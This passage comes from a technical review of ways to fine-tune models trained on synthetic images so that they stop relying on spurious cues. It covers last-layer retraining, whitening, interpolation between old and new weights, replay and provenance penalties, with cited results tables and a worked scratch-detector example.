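| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA hair colour (gender) | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (negation words) | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments toxicity (groups mentioned) | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Average accuracy weights each group by how common it was in training, so it is the counterpart of synthetic accuracy here. It fell by up to five points.

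Retraining the last layer works only if the frozen layers have learned the core feature. They had on Waterbirds, where a network trained on pictures whose background always matched the type of bird scored 38.4% in its worst group, but 94% when the same birds were shown on plain grey. Starting from ImageNet weights probably helped that network. A harder test used no such pretraining. The top half of each training picture showed a digit that always matched the label, and the bottom half showed a car or a truck. A new last layer could not reliably identify the vehicle from the frozen features. It succeeded when 1% of the training pictures broke the pattern, or when the bottom half showed something simpler, such as clothing.

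Even with the core feature available, the fit can favour the cue. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace this to the usual penalty on large weights. Let *v*ₖ be the influence of a feature direction on the score, measured per standard deviation, and *λ*ₖ the variance of that direction. The penalty is then

Σ *v*ₖ² / *λ*ₖ,

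so a direction with 25 times the variance gets the same influence for a twenty-fifth of the cost. Cues are often high-variance directions. *Whitening* rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, which removes the discount, and it does not require anyone to know what the cue is.

In their simulated data, the cue is five times as large as the core feature and agrees with the label in 90% of training examples. For large samples with more noise features than examples, their theorem gives the core feature an influence of 0.97 after whitening and the cue 0.02. As the agreement approaches 100%, both influences approach about 0.5. Whitening therefore makes better use of examples where the cue and the label disagree, but it still needs them. It also inflates meaningless directions when there are about as many features as examples. Holstege and colleagues reduce this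 problem with a more cautious estimate of the variances.

#### Where the damage lies

Whether to retrain the last layers depends on which layers synthetic training harmed. In *Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real*, Hennicke, Adriano and colleagues (2024) trained different layers of a network on either real photographs or images from Stable Diffusion, and found that most of the loss in accuracy came from the final layers. Fine-tuning only those layers on real data gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of real images.

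Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, found differences much earlier in the network. They used CIFAKE, a set of 60,000 generated pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and compared the internal activations of networks trained on generated and on real pictures. The differences began at the first feature layer when the generated pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the early layers barely differed when the generator matched the brightness and colour of real photographs more closely.

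The two results can both hold, because Hennicke and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy, and a difference in activations need not affect accuracy if later layers compensate for it. Still, a generator with unrealistic colours could plausibly distort early features, and replacing the last layer cannot repair those features.

#### Training the last layer first

Full fine-tuning can repair features, but it can also damage them. Kumar and colleagues compared it with last-layer retraining on ten pairs of test sets, where one set in each pair resembled the fine-tuning data and the other did not. On the sets that resembled the fine-tuning data, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and last-layer retraining averaged 83%. On the other sets, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and last-layer retraining 66%.

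Full fine-tuning can weaken useful features learned from synthetic data, an effect called *feature distortion*. Suppose a model with two inputs has learned the feature *x*₁ + *x*₂ from synthetic data, and this sum is the right answer. A new last layer multiplies the feature by *v*, which starts at 0, and *x*₂ is 0 in every real example. Retraining only the last layer raises *v* to 1, which makes the model correct for all inputs. Full fine-tuning raises both *v* and the feature's weight on *x*₁ until their product reaches 1. With small training steps, this happens when *v* is 0.79 and the weight is 1.27. The weight on *x*₂ stays at 1 because *x*₂ is always 0 in the real data, so the model fits every real example but responds to *x*₂ with a strength of 0.79 instead of 1.

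The remedy is to train the last layer first and then all the weights. In the example, the error is already zero after the last layer is trained, so full fine-tuning changes nothing. Across the ten test pairs, this sequence beat ordinary full fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar images and 10 on unfamiliar ones, and features moved between 10 and 100 times less. Stopping full fine-tuning early was no substitute, because when the starting features were good and the test images very different, full fine-tuning did not match last-layer retraining on unfamiliar images at any point in the run.

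A scratch detector probably benefits less, because both stages use the same labels and its last layer is already trained. If *v* starts at 0.9 in the example, it ends at 0.95. The sequence protects bad features as well as good ones. In the box experiment by Lubana and colleagues, the model still mostly followed the box afterward. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning could do better on unfamiliar images when the starting features were poor.

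### How far to move the weights

Lowering the learning rate proportionally slows the removal of a shortcut. In the earlier linear example, where one photograph in fifty has a rim, dividing the learning rate by ten increases the number of steps needed from more than 500 to more than 5,000.

Accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution is a poor guide for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on five related datasets, including sketches and photographs chosen to be difficult. After ten passes through the data, models trained with learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by up to 8 points on the other datasets.

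One solution is to fine-tune as usual and then move the weights part of the way back to their original values. The new weights are (1 − *α*)*θ*₀ + *αθ*₁, a point on the straight line between the original weights *θ*₀ and the fine-tuned weights *θ*₁. Setting *α* = 0 gives the original model, and *α* = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. This takes no further training, so a developer can try many values of *α* with little compute.

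| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of the five other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning (*α* = 0) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Halfway (*α* = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| After full fine-tuning (*α* = 1) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

The halfway model beat both of the models it was averaged from on both measures. Wortsman and colleagues recommend *α* = 0.5 when nothing else is known, since it was close to the best value in most of their experiments. Averaging helps partly because the two models make different mistakes and each tends to be more confident where it is more accurate. When only the last layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs, and the more confident model usually determines the prediction. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the technique to language models to combine the varied answers of an early fine-tuning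 checkpoint with the first-try accuracy of a later one.

#### Reading the curve

To apply this to synthetic training, a developer would measure accuracy on real and synthetic data at several values of *α* and plot one against the other. The results should at least match a straight line between the two end points, because picking one of the two models at random for each input achieves that. A curve above the line means the blended weights combine abilities from both models, while a curve below it means blending has damaged both.

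CLIP's starting abilities were worth recovering, but part of the accuracy of a model trained on synthetic data may come from a shortcut. For example, the linear model has weights (0.2, 0.8) after synthetic training and (1.0, 0) after fine-tuning has erased the shortcut. The table gives the margin, which is negative when the answer is wrong.

| *α* | Weights (core, cue) | Rendering | Misleading cue | Misleading cue, faint scratch |
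|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

At the recommended halfway point, the model again misses faint scratches when the rim is misleading. Synthetic accuracy is perfect at every *α*, and real accuracy hardly changes if misleading rims are rare, so the plot would not reveal this problem. The developer should also plot accuracy on photographs with edited rims, and reject any *α* at which it falls noticeably.

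A smooth interpolation curve is no assurance that fine-tuning has removed the shortcut. If Lubana and colleagues are right that a loss barrier separates networks with different mechanisms, interpolation should work best when fine-tuning has left the mechanism largely unchanged. This suits a developer who wants to keep general visual skills better than one who wants to remove a shortcut.

### How many real examples, and which ones

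Paxton and colleagues followed the usual sequence, taking networks fine-tuned on the Stable Diffusion pictures from CIFAKE and training them further on only 10% of the real data. The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the ten classes.

| Network | Synthetic only | 10 further epochs | 150 further epochs | Trained on all the real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
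| MobileNetV2 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

About nine tenths of the improvement came in the first ten epochs (passes through the real images), and further training on the same images added little. Training on a mix of synthetic and real images from the start, with 30% to 40% real, worked about as well as training on real images alone.

The remaining gap does not show that a shortcut survived, because the comparison networks were trained on ten times as many real images. Paxton and colleagues do not report how a network trained on only the 10% of real images performs, and they did not test for any particular cue.

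Another experiment by Paxton and colleagues looks much more like shortcut learning. Frogs were the worst class, so the team replaced only the generated frogs with real ones. In MobileNetV2, recall for frogs rose by 0.91, but precision fell by 0.42 and recall for every other class dropped. The team attributed this to a disturbed balance between classes. A more specific explanation is that the model learned to associate photographs with frogs, because frogs were the only real photographs in the training set. All the test images were photographs, so the model would then label too many of them as frogs. Real examples should therefore cover every class, even when only one class is doing badly.

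#### Balance matters more than retraining itself

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tried to explain why retraining the last layer had seemed, in earlier work, to reduce reliance on a cue even when the new examples were as biased as the old ones. They found little evidence for their first hypothesis, that features of training images collapse together in a way that features of new images do not. They then varied the balance of both the old and new examples, making the groups that contradict the cue anywhere from 5% as large as the others to equally large.

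Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the new set was better balanced than the original, and made it worse when the new set was less balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the results of retraining at a given balance correlated above 0.9 with those of training the whole network at that balance. Retraining on random photographs could therefore strengthen the rim rule if rims happen to go with scratches in those photographs too. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so exact balance is not always best.

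Developers who don't know the cue can look for contradicting examples indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, one of the methods Hill and colleagues examine, gives each example a weight proportional to

exp(−*γp*),

where *p* is the probability that the original model assigned to the correct label, and also adjusts for the size of each class. With *γ* = 4, a photograph to which the model gave a 10% chance of the correct label counts 30 times as much as one to which it gave 95%. Photographs with misleading rims should be among the heavily weighted ones. So will photographs with wrong labels, which an inspector would need to weed out.

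#### Ten of each kind

How many examples are enough depends on how varied the real inputs are. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag, for instance, replies that could injure someone. Developers usually train these probes on synthetic conversations. Checkervarty trained them on 10 to 590 examples and fitted each learning curve with

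*A*(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)⁻ᵏ),

where *A* is performance with *n* examples, *L* and *U* are its lower and upper levels, and *k* is the steepness. The *half-gain size* *m* is the number of examples that yields half of the possible improvement.

For any one kind of conversation, the half-gain size was typically between 7 and 11 generated examples, or between 9 and 17 real ones. How well training on one kind carried over to the others depended on the task. With real examples, a probe for high-stakes situations trained on one kind scored 0.87 on the others, where 0.5 is chance, but a probe for whether a reply follows the user's instruction scored only 0.59. The tests were fairly hard to pass with a shortcut because many paired a good and a bad reply to the same prompt, so the topic didn't distinguish them.

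Checkervarty compared synthetic and real training sets but did not take a probe trained on synthetic data and fine-tune it on real examples. McKenzie and colleagues studied how few real samples such a probe needs in addition to synthetic ones. According to Checkervarty, they found that the point at which more data stops helping depends on the probe's design and on the mix of synthetic and real data.

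If the same holds for images, ten photographs from each lighting set-up would teach the detector more than a hundred from a single set-up. Ten per set-up is probably too few for full fine-tuning, which has to adjust millions of weights, whereas a probe is only a small classifier trained on features that are already good.

### Replaying synthetic examples

Mixing some renderings in with the photographs during fine-tuning, known as *replay*, helps the detector keep recognizing rare defects. Replay also reintroduces whatever the detector learned about rims from the renderings.

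Replay is a form of mixed training, so the linear model from the previous section applies. If a share *r* of the fine-tuning examples are original renderings, long training gives the cue the weight

*w*₂ = *r*(1 − 0.8*w*₁), with *w*₁ = 0.8(1 − *r*²) / (1 − 0.64*r*²).

The weight on the rim cue is 0.07 when a fifth of the examples are renderings and 0.21 when half are. If the developer instead renders new images with rims placed at random on scratched and undamaged parts, the cue predicts nothing in either the renderings or the real data, so its weight goes to 0 whatever the share of renderings. A large network also gains nothing by keeping the rule for renderings alone.

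Kirichenko and colleagues collected figures on texture that show the same trade-off in real networks. The cue here is an object's texture. Stylized ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet repainted by an algorithm so that texture no longer helps with classification. *Shape bias* is the share of images with conflicting shape and texture that a network classifies by shape.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
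|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Stylized images | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Both, then ordinary images again | 20.5% | 76.8% |
| Ordinary images, then last layer on stylized ones | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary images, then last layer on both | 30.6% | 74.5% |

Adding ordinary images to the last-layer retraining prevented a loss of more than 9 points of ordinary accuracy and reduced shape bias by 3.4 points, a worthwhile trade-off. In networks trained from scratch, however, the ordinary images undid most of the effect of the stylized ones, and a final round of training on ordinary images alone undid all of it. These experiments did not replace synthetic data with real data, but the ordinary images have the same role as renderings with their rims intact.

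Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer on equal numbers of ordinary photographs and photographs with randomly swapped backgrounds. The network relied less on backgrounds and kept nearly all of its accuracy on the ordinary photographs. This is encouraging for replay with a randomised cue, although half of the retraining images still had their original backgrounds.

Randomising a cue requires knowing about it and being able to edit it. In a renderer, this usually means changing one setting. It is much harder with a text-to-image generator because nobody chose the cue.

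### Which labels to train on

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust Synthetic-to-Real Transfer for Stereo Matching* that fine-tuning on correct answers can do considerable harm. Stereo matching estimates depth by finding how many pixels each point in a left-hand image has shifted in the right-hand one. They fine-tuned a network trained on 35,454 computer-generated image pairs on 360 real pairs from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. Some runs used the measured shifts as labels, and others used the network's own predictions from before fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of pixels with a large error, so lower is better.

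| Labels in fine-tuning | KITTI 2015 | Middlebury (indoor scenes) | ETH3D (grey-scale scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5.37 | 7.06 | 3.61 |
| True labels | 1.36 | 12.23 | 23.88 |
| The network's own labels | 4.37 | 7.01 | 3.34 |
| True labels, only where the two agree | 1.69 | 10.97 | 19.44 |
| True labels, only where they disagree | 22.01 | 28.06 | 69.88 |
| Own labels, only where they disagree | 8.64 | 11.80 | 11.67 |
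| True and own labels together | 2.75 | 7.40 | 3.64 |
| Teacher–student method | 1.39 | 7.11 | 3.64 |

Two labels agree if they differ by less than three pixels. Fine-tuning on true labels cut the error on new driving scenes by three quarters but raised it more than sixfold on ETH3D. Fine-tuning on the network's own labels avoided that increase, but the network learned little from them.

Zhang and colleagues identify two causes. Where the true label disagrees with the network's prediction, the network has to learn something new, and without enough familiar pixels to steady it, this learning disrupts the rest. Where the two agree, the network can still overfit to tiny differences of less than a pixel. Their remedy uses three copies of the network:

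1. A *student* learns from both kinds of label and is the copy that the developer keeps.
2. A *frozen teacher* never changes and supplies the original predictions.
3. A *moving teacher* follows the student slowly. After each step its weights become *m* times its old weights plus (1 − *m*) times the student's, with *m* between 0 and 1.

The moving teacher indicates what the student has already learned. Where a true label disagrees with the moving teacher's prediction, the method drops the label with a probability equal to the share of such pixels in the image. Where they agree, it blends the two at random, staying within one pixel of the true label. It uses the frozen teacher's predictions only where both teachers agree. The fine-tuned network was nearly as accurate on KITTI as one trained on true labels, and it lost almost no accuracy on other datasets. The benefit was even larger on Booster,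 a dataset with many mirrors and glass surfaces. After fine-tuning on Booster, the network got 93% of ETH3D pixels wrong with true labels and 2.6% with the new method.

This remedy can interfere with shortcut removal. A detector that treats bright rims as scratches will label an undamaged part with a bright rim "scratch", so training it on its own unfiltered labels would reinforce the shortcut. The true label, "no scratch", disagrees with the old prediction, and the method drops some labels that disagree. A developer who adapts the method should exempt from the filter any examples known to contradict the old predictions.

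The study also did not measure how accuracy changed on computer-generated scenes, and it did not track a shortcut. During fine-tuning on real data, Zhang and colleagues did try a technique that other researchers had designed to stop stereo networks from learning shortcuts from synthetic artifacts. It did not help, as the error on ETH3D was 25.72% with the technique and 23.88% without it. They suggest that the harm done by real fine-tuning has different causes.

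The training objective matters too, though less predictably. Shuieh and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning of language models on correct answers with methods that train on preferences between answers, using data that contained false correlations. The preference methods could be more robust in mathematics, but ordinary fine-tuning was more robust on tasks with long and complex contexts.

### Penalising reliance on the wrong regions

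Whoever makes a synthetic image often knows where each pixel came from. Nagano and colleagues use this knowledge, which they call provenance, as an additional training signal. Let *M* be a mask that is 1 on the target object and 0 elsewhere, and *f*_y(*x*) the model's score for the correct label. They add to the usual loss a multiple of

‖(1 − *M*) ⊙ ∇ₓ*f*_y(*x*)‖².

The gradient ∇ₓ*f*_y(*x*) measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and the mask keeps only the pixels outside the object. Minimising this term makes the score insensitive to those outside pixels.

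Such a penalty can act even when the cue is absent. In the linear model, the gradient with respect to the cue is the cue's weight, 0.8, whether or not a rim is present. With a penalty multiplier of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step shrinks that weight by 1%, so it halves in about 69 steps. Weight decay alone took about 14,000 steps in the earlier example. The penalty is less reliable in a deep network, because the network's response to a slight change in a rimless image may be a poor predictor of its response to a full rim.

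On Waterbirds, Nagano and colleagues had an image generator repaint the backgrounds, and treated every pixel that changed substantially as background. Repainting alone raised accuracy from 62.2% to 71.4%, and adding the penalty raised it to 80.7% on average. On two datasets without such a strong planted cue, the penalty added less than a point. On a related object-finding task, using a random mask or penalizing the whole image gave worse results than no penalty, so the gain comes from knowing the regions. The masks can be imperfect, since enlarging or shrinking the object's region by up to 30% lowered the score by less than a point.

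The method is applied during training on synthetic data. Nagano and colleagues did not test whether its effect survives later fine-tuning on photographs, which have no masks. During fine-tuning, a developer could apply the penalty to replayed renderings. The penalty would do nothing against a cue inside the object's own region, such as an unrealistic texture within the scratch. The rim is a borderline case because the renderer draws it around the scratch, so the penalty would cover it only if the mask labels it as background.

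### The choices side by side

| Choice | What it removes | What it preserves | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining on balanced examples | The weight on features that respond to the cue | All lower-layer features | The frozen features lack the core feature or mix it with the cue |
| Last layer first, then all weights | What the examples contradict | Features that the real examples do not exercise | The starting features are poor, or the examples never show the cue |
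| Low learning rate or few steps | Little | Most abilities, and often the shortcut | Contradicting examples are rare |
| Interpolation between old and new weights | Less than the fine-tuning it starts from | Old abilities, often with no loss of real accuracy | The old weights contain a strong shortcut, or a barrier separates old from new |
| More contradicting examples | The shortcut itself, if all weights can change | Nothing in particular | The examples cover few kinds of input or introduce a new pattern |
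| Replay with the cue intact | Nothing | Rare cases and synthetic accuracy | It teaches the shortcut again |
| Replay with the cue randomised | The cue's value in both sources | Rare cases | Nobody knows the cue or can edit it |
| The model's own labels, filtered | Little by themselves | Accuracy on unfamiliar real data | The old predictions follow the shortcut and the filter lets them through |
| Provenance penalty | Reliance on regions outside the object | Use of the object itself | The cue lies inside the object, or no mask exists |
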